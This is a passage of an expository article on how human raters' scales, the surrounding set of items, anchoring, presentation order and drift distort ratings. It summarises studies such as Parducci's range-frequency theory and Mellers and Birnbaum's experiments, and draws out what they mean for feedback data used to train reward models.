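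Later work used RankME on a larger scale and also relied on the order of the ratings. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) used it to compare 20 programs and a baseline in a competition. *Automatic Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2019) then used relative rankings from that competition to train and test a network that predicts the quality of text, much as a reward model does. The network scores two texts, and training penalises it unless the better text scores higher by a margin.

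*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tested four rating formats on computer-written replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 workers per format. One group used a six-point Likert scale. Two groups gave each reply a number relative to a human-written reply, whose value was set at 100 for one group and calculated by a program for the other. The last group ranked the replies from best to worst, a form of best-worst scaling.

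With the reference fixed at 100, agreement was 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence. The Likert scale scored 0.59 and 0.77, and best-worst scaling 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the Likert scale's disadvantage came from some workers rating higher overall than others. On a measure unaffected by these differences in overall level, its scores rose to 0.75 and 0.83, while the other formats' scores stayed the same. The Likert scale then scored slightly higher than the magnitude format with calculated references on coherence (0.83 against 0.81), but still lower on readability (0.75 against 0.83).

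Workers may also have agreed partly because they all saw the same reference number. In the group given a fixed reference of 100, ratings of readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers stayed close to the reference number whichever quality they were judging. The agreement of 0.95 for readability was also one of the few in the study that were not statistically significant.

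Lammerts and colleagues came closer to testing a fully free scale. They showed people 40 posts with a fictional platform's decisions about whether each was hate speech, and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. They planned for 68 people to answer with any number they liked and another 68 to use a 100-level scale. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.78 for the free numbers and 0.44 for the fixed scale.

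The advantage of free numbers was very uneven. For hateful posts that the platform had missed, alpha was 0.92 with free numbers and 0.14 with the fixed scale, but for correct decisions it was 0.11 or below in both formats. People using free numbers also had to estimate the lengths of lines first, and the researchers dropped those who did badly, so this extra screening may have raised agreement. The questions ranked in almost the same order in both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the median answers.

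Fixed scales did better than magnitude estimation when people rated dot patterns. Mellers and Birnbaum compared how strongly ratings differed between patterns with how inconsistently people rated them. This ratio was above 120 in five of six groups using fixed scales, but in only two of twelve using magnitude estimation. An earlier researcher had found magnitude estimation more sensitive, but Mellers and Birnbaum suspect this was because the fixed scale in that study had no warm-up and no examples for its endpoints. Good reference examples may therefore matter more than whether raters choose their own numbers.

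### Dollar awards without a modulus

Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein tested whether money, which has a true zero and a familiar unit, avoids the problem of private scales. Their study, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), looked at punitive damages, which courts impose to punish a defendant. They had 899 people eligible for jury service consider cases in which a company had injured someone. Their judgements included how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, both on scales from 0 to 6, and how many dollars it should pay in punitive damages.

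People largely agreed in their ratings of outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards for the same case varied enormously. Kahneman and colleagues explain this as magnitude estimation without a modulus, meaning that people chose numbers with no shared reference value. Two people may both want severe punishment, but one expresses that as $100,000 and the other as $10 million. Agreement was much better when the researchers compared only how each person's awards ranked the cases.

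An essay on Read the Sequences suggests that something similar happens when people predict how many years it will take to build advanced AI. They may be expressing how hard the problem feels, with 50, 100 or 500 all meaning "extremely hard".

A researcher who has several awards from the same person can estimate that person's unit and divide it out. A real jury decides only one case, so a $10 million award could reflect either unusual outrage or an unusually large unit. The same ambiguity arises when a rater contributes only one freely chosen number to a reward model's training data.

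## How the set of items shown changes the ratings

People rate the same item differently depending on which other items they see, so knowing a rater's unit and endpoints is not enough to interpret a rating. An answer that stands out among poor ones gets a lower rating among good ones. The psychologist Allen Parducci studied this effect from the 1960s onwards, and the resulting range-frequency theory predicts the size of the shift.

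### Place in the range and rank among the items

The theory describes a rating as a compromise between two tendencies. People tend to divide the range between the worst and the best item into equal parts, one for each number on the scale. They also tend to use all the numbers equally often. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the compromise as a weighted average:

$$J = wR + (1 - w)F$$

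$R$ is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. $F$ is its percentile rank as a proportion, meaning the share of the items that are worse. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The result, $J$, also runs from 0 to 1, and the rater stretches it to fit the scale. On a scale from $L$ to $U$, the rating is

$$y = L + (U - L)J$$

A rater who makes up a scale chooses its endpoints, $L$ and $U$, but the context determines $R$ and $F$. Two raters who choose the same endpoints can therefore have different response functions.

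Suppose an answer lies 60 per cent of the way from the worst answer to the best, and $w$ is 0.5. Among mostly poor answers it might beat 80 per cent of the set, so $J$ is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, which gives a rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among mostly good answers, with the same best and worst answers, it might beat only 30 per cent, so $J$ is 0.45 and the rating is 3.7.

Mellers and Birnbaum tested nearly this situation in their experiments on dot patterns. Each student saw 11 patterns on one sheet. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five were light for about half the students (14 to 23 dots) and fairly dark for the rest (47 to 77 dots). If perceived darkness grows with the logarithm of the number of dots, the 40-dot pattern has the same range value and the same two ranks as the answer above. The table gives the theory's predictions for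 all six shared patterns, again with $w$ = 0.5 and a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dots | Place in range | Rank in mostly light set | Predicted rating | Rank in mostly dark set | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 1 | 7.0 |

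The students' average ratings had the general shape the theory predicts. In the mostly light set they rose steeply at first and then flattened, and in the mostly dark set they rose slowly at first and then steeply. This happened on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-100 scale, and on the 1-to-5 scale it happened whether or not the instructions tied the ends to the lightest and darkest patterns. Fixing the ends of a scale with examples therefore does not stop the ratings in between from shifting.

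The shift can be large enough that pooling the ratings reverses the order of two items. In the table, the 27-dot pattern gets a 4.3 from students who see mostly light patterns, and the darker 40-dot pattern gets a 3.7 from students who see mostly dark ones. Mellers and Birnbaum found a reversal of this kind in their magnitude estimates. A group that saw mostly light patterns, with sample answers up to 900, gave the 27-dot pattern a higher number than a group that saw mostly dark patterns gave the 40-dot one. Yet every group judged the 40-dot pattern darker.

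Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments on money, squares, dots, numbers, sweetness and the pleasantness of faces. In each, an item near the middle of the range got a higher rating when most of the others were low. The difference was between 0.11 and 0.42 of the whole scale, with a median of about a fifth, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The experimenters made the sets lopsided on purpose, so these figures show how large the effect can be and may not be typical.

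### Average ratings and a new best item

Context changes the average rating of a whole set as well, but in the opposite direction. Ranks always average about 0.5, whatever the items are like, so only the range part of the formula can move the mean:

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{S} - M}{\text{range}}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average value of the items and $M$ is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values. In one of Parducci's experiments, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated how satisfying each was from 1 to 7. Both groups won an average of 14 cents a card, but the first group's sums ranged from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly near the top, while the second group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly near the bottom. With $w$ = 0.5, the formula predicts average ratings of about 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. The actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4.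 So one batch of answers can get a higher average rating than another without being better.

Parducci also calculates the effect of replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins. People would win more money, but their predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because every smaller sum would be lower in the wider range.

The prediction assumes that the top number is fixed. A rater who may extend the scale could respond to the 30 cents by adding a higher number, and the two formulas above can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose a rater on a 1-to-7 scale has seen many clips, evenly spread over six equal steps of quality, and has given a clip in the middle a 4. The next clip is one step better than the best so far. On the fixed scale, with range and rank weighted equally, the middle clip's rating falls to 3.8. If the rater adds an 8 and goes only by range,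 the middle clip keeps its 4 because the scale has grown in proportion to the range of quality. If the rater adds an 8 but still gives rank half the weight, the middle clip rises to 4.25, because spreading the clips evenly over the longer scale means using higher numbers. Extending the scale therefore fully protects the old ratings only if the rater ignores rank. This calculation assumes that the theory holds for scales people can extend.

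### More categories, or categories of one's own

A finer scale may not reliably weaken context effects. In early work, Parducci found that these effects shrank as the number of categories grew. When people rated five different items, some much more common than others, he found only a small effect on a 100-point scale. But Mellers and Birnbaum, who report this result, found a large effect on their own 100-point scale, with 11 patterns that each appeared once.

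Parducci had also found that context effects grow with the number of distinct items, so the contrast probably comes from repetition. Suppose people rate squares on a ten-number scale, and four in every ten squares are the same small size. To use the numbers equally often, a person would have to give that one size four different ratings, even though the squares are plainly identical. With only two numbers, the person can easily use both equally often by giving the small squares and a few others the lower number and the rest the higher one. A finer scale therefore limits the tendency to use the numbers equally often, but only when items repeat. If every item is different, people can spread them over as many numbers as the scale has.

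Clips and written answers are nearly always different, like the 11 dot patterns, so developers can't count on a finer scale to reduce context effects. The researchers chose the number of categories in these experiments, whereas Kharyal and colleagues' participants chose their own. If having fewer categories also increases context effects on self-made scales, the participants who used the fewest categories gave the ratings that depended most on the other clips. This is uncertain, because the benefit of extra categories may depend on repeating items, and people who prefer few categories may differ in other ways.

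### Whether context changes the judgement or the report

Showing an answer alongside good ones might lower its judged quality, or it might change only the response function. To test this with dot patterns, Mellers and Birnbaum asked another 80 students to compare pairs of them. Some rated how different two patterns were in darkness, on a scale from −90 to 90, and others estimated the ratio. Going from 12 dots to 18 and going from 60 to 90 are both 50% increases. When students rated single patterns, their ratings rose by 1.8 points from 12 to 18 dots and 0.9 points from 60 to 90 if they saw mostly light patterns, but by 0.9 and 1.8 points if they saw mostly dark ones (see the table above). If those ratings showed how dark the patterns looked, students comparing pairs in the two contexts should also have disagreed about which pair was further apart.

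Both groups put the differences in much the same order, and so did the students who estimated ratios. Mellers and Birnbaum then estimated a darkness value for each pattern from these answers, assuming that people subtract one value from the other. They let the values differ between the two contexts, but the values came out nearly identical. The model left only about half a per cent of the systematic variation unexplained. So the other patterns shown changed how students reported a pattern's darkness but, as far as this test could detect, not how dark it seemed to them.

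Dot patterns have only one quality to judge. *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1983) came closer to the rating of answers by having 160 students rate the overall performance of imaginary classmates from 1 to 9. Most of the students saw two exam scores for each classmate. When the class had mostly low totals, a good second exam raised the rating more for someone who had done badly on the first than for someone who had done well. When the class had mostly high totals, it raised the rating more for someone who had done well on the first. Individual ratings followed the group's pattern for 39 of the 52 students who rated the mostly low class and 37 of the 54 who rated the mostly high class.

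Mellers and Birnbaum explain the patterns in both classes with a plain sum of the two exam scores. When most totals are low, a few extra points move a weak student past many classmates but a strong student past very few, so the same improvement raises the rating less at the top. Anyone who had studied only one class could easily have concluded that students use a special rule for combining exams, such as giving extra credit for one good performance, but that rule would have to reverse from one class to the next. Similarly, if people give answers a single overall rating and most answers in the set are poor, a reward model trained by regression could learn that accuracy counts for less in a well-written answer, although no rater thinks so.

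The estimated values did change with the set of items shown when people compared unlike things. In their third dot experiment, Mellers and Birnbaum asked 157 students to compare the darkness of a pattern with the size of a circle, and to rate the "total intensity" of the two together. Everyone saw the same circles, but the patterns came from one of four sets. The estimated darkness of a pattern with 27 dots, relative to the circles, was higher when most of the other patterns were light. The estimated differences between patterns were also larger when the patterns came from a narrower range.

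Mellers and Birnbaum conclude that people first place each item among others of its own kind and only then compare across kinds. Similarly, in an earlier study by Mellers, people thought a professor's salary was fair when its position among the salaries matched the professor's position in merit. However, the values in the circle experiment curved less than range-frequency theory predicts, so the theory predicts the direction of the shift better than its size.

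### What this implies for comparisons

Comparing two answers to the same prompt on the same quality resembles comparing two dot patterns. If the parallel holds, a rater who has seen mostly poor answers and one who has seen mostly good ones should still agree about which of the two is better, even when their ratings differ by more than a point. This supports using comparisons when raters see different sets, but only indirectly, because the students rated the gaps between patterns, whereas raters in Bradley-Terry training only choose the better answer.

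But raters often have to weigh different qualities, as when one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder. If the answers a rater has seen vary greatly in accuracy but hardly at all in tone, the circle experiment suggests that a small difference in tone will count for more than it otherwise would. Mellers and Birnbaum used two exams with the same spread of scores, but they write that with very different spreads, the results might have resembled those from comparing different kinds of things. Choosing the better of a poem and a proof would be an even clearer case of such a comparison.

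Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one response brings back part of the problem. The annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference, for instance, judged whether one response was slightly better or much better than another. This is a rating of a difference, so the other differences an annotator has seen can shift it. Among pairs that are nearly tied, a modest advantage may look like "much better". Mellers and Birnbaum expected such an effect but did not test for it with the dots, because they did not systematically vary the size of the differences. Mellers did vary the size of the differences in the salary study, and people's judgements of unfairness changed as a result.

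*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract on colour, raises a doubt about the result itself. Two groups of people judged the similarity of colours without sorting them into categories, and the researchers used each group's answers to make a map on which similar colours lie close together. For one group, 90 per cent of the colours came from one category, and for the other the two categories were equally common. The distances on the two maps differed, so context had changed the comparisons too. Similarity differs from preference, and people need not change which of two answers they prefer just because the answers have come to seem more alike. But the distances between answers in a reward model come from people's comparisons, and they could shift even while the order of the answers stays the same.

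### From dots to satisfaction, text and behaviour

The principle also applies outside sensory judgments. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked 152 students how much they would agree that feedback on their work was prompt if it took a given number of days. Each student rated a list of 11 waiting times on a five-point scale. Two of the lists ran from 9 to 63 days and had the same average, but a wait of 23 days was the second shortest on one and the fifth shortest on the other. Students were less dissatisfied with the 23-day wait when it was the second shortest. Since the lists had the same range and average, only rank can explain the difference. The same pattern appeared when the numbers described how often lecturers were interesting or how often students could reach staff.

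In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues asked students what they believed happened at other universities. The beliefs varied widely, and students were more satisfied when they thought their own university ranked higher. People therefore make comparisons with things they remember as well as with what the experimenter shows them. An annotator who uses a strong chatbot every day probably compares weak answers with that chatbot's, so a developer who knows exactly which items each rater saw still knows only part of the context.

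Researchers also disagree about how people form their ratings. Brown and colleagues prefer an account in which people compare an item with a few others they recall and count how many rank below it. A student who recalls seven waiting times, five of them shorter than 15 days, would put a 15-day wait at 5/7. Brown and colleagues show that an extended version of this account can explain the effects of range without assuming that people judge the range separately. The weighted average may therefore describe ratings well without describing how people arrive at them.

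Averages may also hide differences between people. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, repeated Parducci's card experiment with 69 payments in credits. Both groups received 966 credits in total. The group whose payments were mostly near the top of their range gave an average satisfaction rating of 4.49, and the other group 3.77. When the researchers fitted each person's ratings separately, range-frequency theory did best for 21 of the 37 people whose data they kept. Range alone was enough for eight, and rank alone for the other eight. The two groups were equally satisfied with their final reward of five sweets, so a context effect on each rating need not affect a judgement of the whole. A second experiment, in which people did not rate the individual payments, did find an effect on the overall judgement.

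Raters often have to judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful or innocuous. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar task in which people judged whether requests were ethical. As unethical requests became rare, people began to reject innocuous ones. Across experiments with colours, faces and requests, such shifts could persist even when people were warned about them or paid to resist them. Range-frequency theory offers an explanation, because a borderline request ranks as more unethical once the worst ones are gone. The abstract on colours reports that both this theory and a rival theory of how people set their criteria can predict the size and timing of the shift in colour judgments. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 abstract, mentions findings that the effect depends on the social setting.

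There is much less direct evidence from annotators. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were, and one of them noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. The direction fits the theory, but this is one person's impression, and it concerns the preceding texts rather than the whole set. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared emotion ratings of the same utterances in their original context and in random order. The ratings differed, and raters agreed more when the order was random. But raters who saw the original context also learned what the conversation was about, so the two conditions differed in more than the standard of comparison.

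Language models used as raters may have a similar tendency. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated outcomes from −50 to 50. Their ratings followed a curve when they judged outcomes one at a time, and came closer to a straight line when they judged many together. Range-frequency theory predicts this change, according to the paper. The change could also occur because models spread their ratings over the available numbers when they see a list, and the researchers had not yet repeated the test without fixed endpoints.

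Together, the satisfaction studies make it likely that ratings of text and behaviour depend on the other items shown. The size of the effect is much less certain. None of these studies ran the experiment that would measure it, in which two groups of annotators rate the same answers, one group seeing them among mostly good answers and the other among mostly poor ones.

### Recovering values that don't depend on the context

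If the theory is right, its equation can also run backwards. One subtracts the part of the rating that comes from rank and rescales the rest:

$$R = \frac{J - (1 - w)F}{w}$$

The answer from the first example had a $J$ of 0.70 among poor answers and 0.45 among good ones. Subtracting half of each rank (0.40 and 0.15) leaves 0.30 in both cases, and dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.6.

The weight can be estimated from the ratings. When the same item appears in two sets with the same endpoints, $R$ is equal in both, so the whole difference in $J$ comes from rank. Here $J$ differs by 0.25 and rank by 0.5, so $1 - w$ is 0.5. With more items and sets, a program can search for the single weight and set of values that best fit all the ratings. This also tests the theory, because if no such values fit, the theory is wrong for those data.

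Birnbaum developed this approach in 1974 by asking people to rate how large numbers seemed, using nine differently distributed sets of numbers between 108 and 992. The ratings depended strongly on the set, but a single list of underlying values accounted for them. These values rose almost in proportion to the numbers, with slightly smaller steps towards the top. Mellers and Birnbaum applied the same approach to the ratings of imaginary classmates. They estimated a value for each pair of exam scores without requiring it to be a sum, and the fitted ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the average ratings. The values were very nearly sums anyway, which is some evidence that the method had found the students' impressions and not just a curve that fit the ratings.

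These were average ratings from groups of students, each of whom had seen a set that the researchers designed. For an ordinary feedback dataset, a developer would need to know which items each rater saw, and would need some items that several raters judged in different sets. The sets should also have the same best and worst items, because otherwise $R$ refers to a different range for each set. The method also divides by $w$, so it doesn't work for people who rate only by rank. Eight of Tripp and Brown's 37 participants were best described that way. Their ratings show the order of the payments, but not how far apart the payments seemed to them.

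A simpler precaution is to give each rater a random selection from the same pool. If an answer is better than 60 per cent of the pool, the share of answers it beats in a random selection of 100 will typically differ from that by about 5 percentage points, which changes a rating on a 1-to-7 scale by only 0.15 points if $w$ is 0.5. With selections of ten, the typical error is nearly half a point. Random selection makes the raters' contexts similar, but the pool itself can still distort everyone's ratings in the same way. If it consists mostly of poor answers, regression on those ratings will estimate an improvement between two poor answers as larger than an equal improvement between two good ones.

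## How the first items and the previous item affect a rating

Range-frequency theory describes raters who already know the whole set of items. In practice, raters see one item at a time, so they rate the first clip with nothing to compare it to and the twentieth after seeing nineteen others. This means the order of the items can change the ratings even when everyone sees the same set.

### Suggested numbers, first items and the item just rated

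Researchers use the word "anchoring" for several effects. In the sense that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974, a number that someone has just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. In an example from *Anchoring without scale distortion*, people estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower after comparing it with either 800 or 100 metres, and those who compared it with 800 give higher estimates on average.

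The first few items can also affect how a rater uses the scale. A rater who starts with very bad clips may use up the middle numbers on the least bad of them, and then has to fit all the better clips near the top. Finally, carry-over from the item just rated can move the next rating towards that item's rating (assimilation) or away from it (contrast).

Suppose a rater would normally give a clip a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table uses invented numbers to show how each effect alone might change that rating.

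| What came before | Effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions mentioned 2 as a sample rating | Anchoring on a suggested number | 4 |
| The first clips of the session were dreadful | First items set the scale | 8 |
| The previous clip was excellent and got a 10 | Assimilation | 7 |
| The previous clip was excellent and got a 10 | Contrast | 5 |

A suggested number might change the response function without changing judged quality. According to scale distortion theory, after people have thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems a small number, so they choose a larger one to express the same impression of the Eiffel Tower's height. A rater's own numbers can have a similar influence. *Variations on anchoring* (2019) describes experiments in which people make two estimates in a row, such as the weights of two animals, and the first influences the second. It can therefore be hard to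 tell anchoring from assimilation to the previous rating.

### A reference reply worth 100

Santhanam and Shaikh suspected in 2019 that workers stay close to a reference number whatever quality they are judging. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* by showing only about half of their 77 online workers a reference, which was a human-written reply with a preset value of 100. All the workers rated the readability and coherence of chatbot replies in 50 conversations, using any numbers they liked. Some rated both qualities on one screen, and the rest used separate screens.

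| Layout | Average rating without the reference | Average rating with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| One question per screen | 61.3 | 69.0 |

The reference also increased agreement between workers in three of the four comparisons. The largest increase was for coherence on separate screens, from 0.15 to 0.73.

These averages moved towards 100, which is consistent with anchoring. But Santhanam and colleagues point out that the number and the human-written text always appeared together, so either could have caused the change. Also, workers without a reference each had to choose a unit. A modulus is meant to supply a common one, so the higher averages aren't necessarily errors.

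The effect also came almost entirely from slow workers. Among those who took less than the average time, the reference raised the average rating by only about 2 points in either layout. Among slower workers it raised the average from 39.7 to 72.4 with both questions on one screen, and from 58.8 to 83.0 with separate screens. Only 11 of these slower workers had no reference. (The paper gives conflicting group sizes, and this count is the one that reproduces its overall averages.)

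### How quickly a scale settles

Raters may need many items before their scale settles. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators, who scored how positive customer reviews were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator's error was the distance between their score and the average score a large group had given the same review. When annotators rated reviews in random order, the error was 19 per cent higher for the first five reviews than for the last five, and it had not levelled off after 15 reviews.

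In some of the experiments, every annotator started with the most positive or the most negative reviews. Scores were lower overall after a positive start and higher after a negative one. They moved away from the first reviews, which fits the idea that the first items set the scale. Toker and colleagues call this effect anchoring, but in anchoring a suggested number pulls estimates towards it.

This effect may be stronger for raters who choose their own numbers. When students could assign any number to triangles, Foley and colleagues found a larger shift than a five-point scale allows.

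### Towards the last number, away from the last item

Assimilation and contrast can occur in the same rating. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, showed this with 25 people who estimated the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs. Each person saw the chairs in a different random order. The researchers then predicted the logarithm of each estimate from three other logarithms:

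$$\log J_n = a + 0.51 \log P_n - 0.03 \log P_{n-1} + 0.16 \log J_{n-1}$$

$J_n$ is the estimate for the current chair, $P_n$ is its true price, and the subscript $n-1$ marks the previous chair. The coefficients are averages over the 25 people. With the other quantities held constant, the current estimate was about 12 per cent higher when the previous estimate was twice as high, and about 2 per cent lower when the previous chair's true price was twice as high. People's estimates thus moved towards the number they had just given and slightly away from the true price of the chair they had just seen.

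Matthews and Stewart found no reliable effect of one chair on the estimate two chairs later. A slow change in someone's general price level should have made those estimates alike too, so it probably doesn't explain why neighbouring estimates were alike. The previous chair's price and estimate together accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation, so carry-over had only a small effect on estimates.

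In a later experiment, feedback on the true prices made people's estimates shift less toward their previous estimate. It also changed the effect of the previous item from contrast to assimilation. People who rate clips or answers rarely get such feedback, so the first experiment is a better guide to how they rate.

Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, suggest how contrast could build up from one item to the next. They asked 64 students to estimate the percentage of black or white dots in 693 displays. Students gave higher estimates when most of the displays they saw had low percentages. In the model that Ren and colleagues fitted, people compare each item with a reference point $L$, which moves part of the way towards every new item $x$:

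$$L_{n+1} = L_n + \alpha(x_n - L_n)$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, an excellent clip moves the reference point a fifth of the way towards itself, and ten clips later only 11 per cent of that movement remains. Under this rule, the first items would have a large influence at the start, which would then fade. The rule explained only part of the students' behaviour, and the previous display had a separate effect.

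### Carry-over in annotation

The best-known evidence from annotation comes from *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017), which reanalysed existing datasets, including one in which workers rated machine translations on a 100-point slider. Each worker rated 100 items in a row, and at least 15 workers rated the same items in the same order. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale by subtracting each worker's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then tested whether a rating depended on the one before it, after allowing for the translation's average rating.

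When good workers rated an item one standard deviation higher, they rated the next item 0.03 standard deviations higher on average. This increase fell from 0.044 in the first third of the items to 0.015 in the last third, which fits the idea that people need time to settle on a scale. Among workers whose ratings were poor enough to be rejected, the increase was 0.19 overall and didn't fall.

In a simpler comparison, translations that followed a high-rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-rated one. A coefficient of 0.03 would imply a difference of only about 0.07. The two figures probably differ because every worker rated the translations in the same order. The average rating used as a control therefore already contained some of the bias, and some of the 0.18 may reflect which translations happened to come after good ones.

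Yes-or-no tasks showed the opposite pattern. When good workers judged which of two events happened first, the odds of a given answer were 43 per cent lower if they had just given it. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which a worker who expects equal numbers of both answers thinks the other one is due. When good workers rated the emotions in headlines, a third task, they showed no significant carry-over. They rated several emotions for each headline, so other ratings always came between two ratings of the same emotion.

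*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed the effect of an item's position in the batch, using 44,550 judgements by 908 annotators who each labelled up to 50 tweets. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to report hate speech at the fiftieth tweet than at the first, and 4.5 points less likely to report offensive language. The 15 annotators of a batch all saw the tweets in the same order, so Beck and colleagues could not separate contrast from learning or fatigue, but they think fatigue or boredom is a plausible cause.

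### What random order can and cannot do

Suppose a clip's rating rises by 0.1 for every point by which the previous clip was better than average. If the previous clip was 3 points better than average, the rating is 0.3 points too high. When 15 raters see the clips in the same order, they all make this error, so averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. Mathur and colleagues found something similar when they averaged 15 workers' ratings, which reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12.

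If each rater gets a different random order, the clip sometimes follows a good one and sometimes a bad one. For $n$ raters, the typical error in the clip's average rating is

$$\frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ is the share carried over and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among the clips. With $c$ = 0.1 and $\sigma$ = 2 points, the typical error is 0.2 points for one rater and 0.05 points for the average of 15.

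With one rater and one rating per clip, $n$ is 1, so the full error stays in the data. Matthews and Stewart's participants each saw the items in a random order, and 23 of the 25 still leaned towards their previous estimate. Random order does prevent the errors from correlating with particular kinds of clip, so a reward model trained on many similar clips can average out some of the errors.

Shuffling can't remove the effect of the first items, because each rater starts only once. If dreadful early clips lead someone to use high numbers for the rest of the session, shuffling the remaining clips won't lower those numbers. Differences in starting point tend to cancel in the average when many people rate each clip, but not when only one or two do, or when a reward model is trained on one person's ratings, as in Kharyal and colleagues' study.

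Giving each annotator a different order also doesn't remove effects that push everyone in the same direction. If the tweet study had done this, the decline in reports would have affected all tweets about equally, but the overall rate would still have been too low. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which two annotators labelled items from research papers in random order, makes the same distinction between absolute rates and comparisons between groups of items, which such changes affect less.

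Giving each rater a separate random order may also reduce agreement. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that its annotators' scores differed partly because each annotator saw the texts in a different order. But a shared order can raise agreement by leading raters to make the same errors, so higher agreement isn't a reason to use one.

### What a practice session must contain

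Random order leaves the start of each session to chance, so developers need to choose the first items. Toker and colleagues tested this by adding three practice reviews whose scores they did not use. The average error on the food reviews that followed was 0.58 points without practice, 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.47 after three chosen ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the reviews rather than from practice alone.

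The selection rules came from a statistical model of which opening reviews led to small errors. The first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be close to the middle of the scale. Annotators should largely agree about the second and third. The same rules reduced errors on hotel reviews by 24 per cent. However, the model correctly distinguished high from low errors only 61 per cent of the time, so the experiments are better evidence for the chosen sets of reviews than for each individual rule.

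None of the rules calls for a very positive review. The rules may be enough for a five-point scale whose ends have verbal descriptions, but on a self-made scale only the items show the rater how much room to leave. A practice set for such a scale should include items close to the best and the worst that the rater will see. Random selection is unreliable, because ten random items have a 59 per cent chance of missing the best tenth of the pool, the worst tenth or both. In live training, the agent hasn't yet produced its best behaviour, so developers could use clips from a more skilled agent or a human demonstration.

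The practice set also needs items between these extremes, in roughly the same proportions as the main set, because ratings depend on rank as well as range. If the practice items are mostly poor and the main items are mostly good, the rater has to adjust again once the ratings count. The number of practice items needed is uncertain, since Toker and colleagues chose three arbitrarily and recommend testing sets of different sizes. Starting with a middling item and discarding the first rating or two after practice would be easy precautions.

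When participants choose how much to practise, as in Kharyal and colleagues' study, someone who stops after three clips may start the main task with a very different idea of the range from someone who rates thirty. Giving everyone the same practice set avoids this. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters independently scored the same five recorded sessions and discussed their disagreements with a moderator. They then scored 209 sessions, with the order randomised across raters.

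The practice instructions should also avoid sample ratings, since Mellers and Birnbaum's students gave higher numbers after seeing examples with higher numbers. Raters can then choose their own numbers after seeing the range of items the scale must cover. Their numbers will still differ from one another's unless the developer adds anchor items with agreed ratings.

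## How a rater's scale changes over time

A good practice set gives raters a sensible starting scale, but that scale can keep changing for as long as they work. The previous item's effect on a rating fades almost at once, but other changes last, so a 6 from the first week may not mean the same thing as a 6 from the fourth.

A rater may score the same item differently over time for four reasons. The rater may extend the scale. In scale drift, the response function changes, so the rater thinks as well of an old item as before but would now give it a different number. In criteria drift, the rater changes what counts as good, which alters the judged quality itself. Fatigue and inattention weaken the relationship between judged quality and the number, because the rater looks less carefully or repeats a convenient rating.

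Suppose a rater gives answers A, B, C and D ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, then rates them again a month later without recognising them. The table uses invented numbers to show how each change alone might affect the second ratings.

| What changed in between | Second ratings of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|
| Extension: the rater added a 9 for a superb new answer | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Scale drift: the rater became stricter | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
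| Criteria drift: the rater now wants sources, which B and D lack | 2, 2, 6, 5 |
| Fatigue or inattention | 5, 5, 4, 6 |

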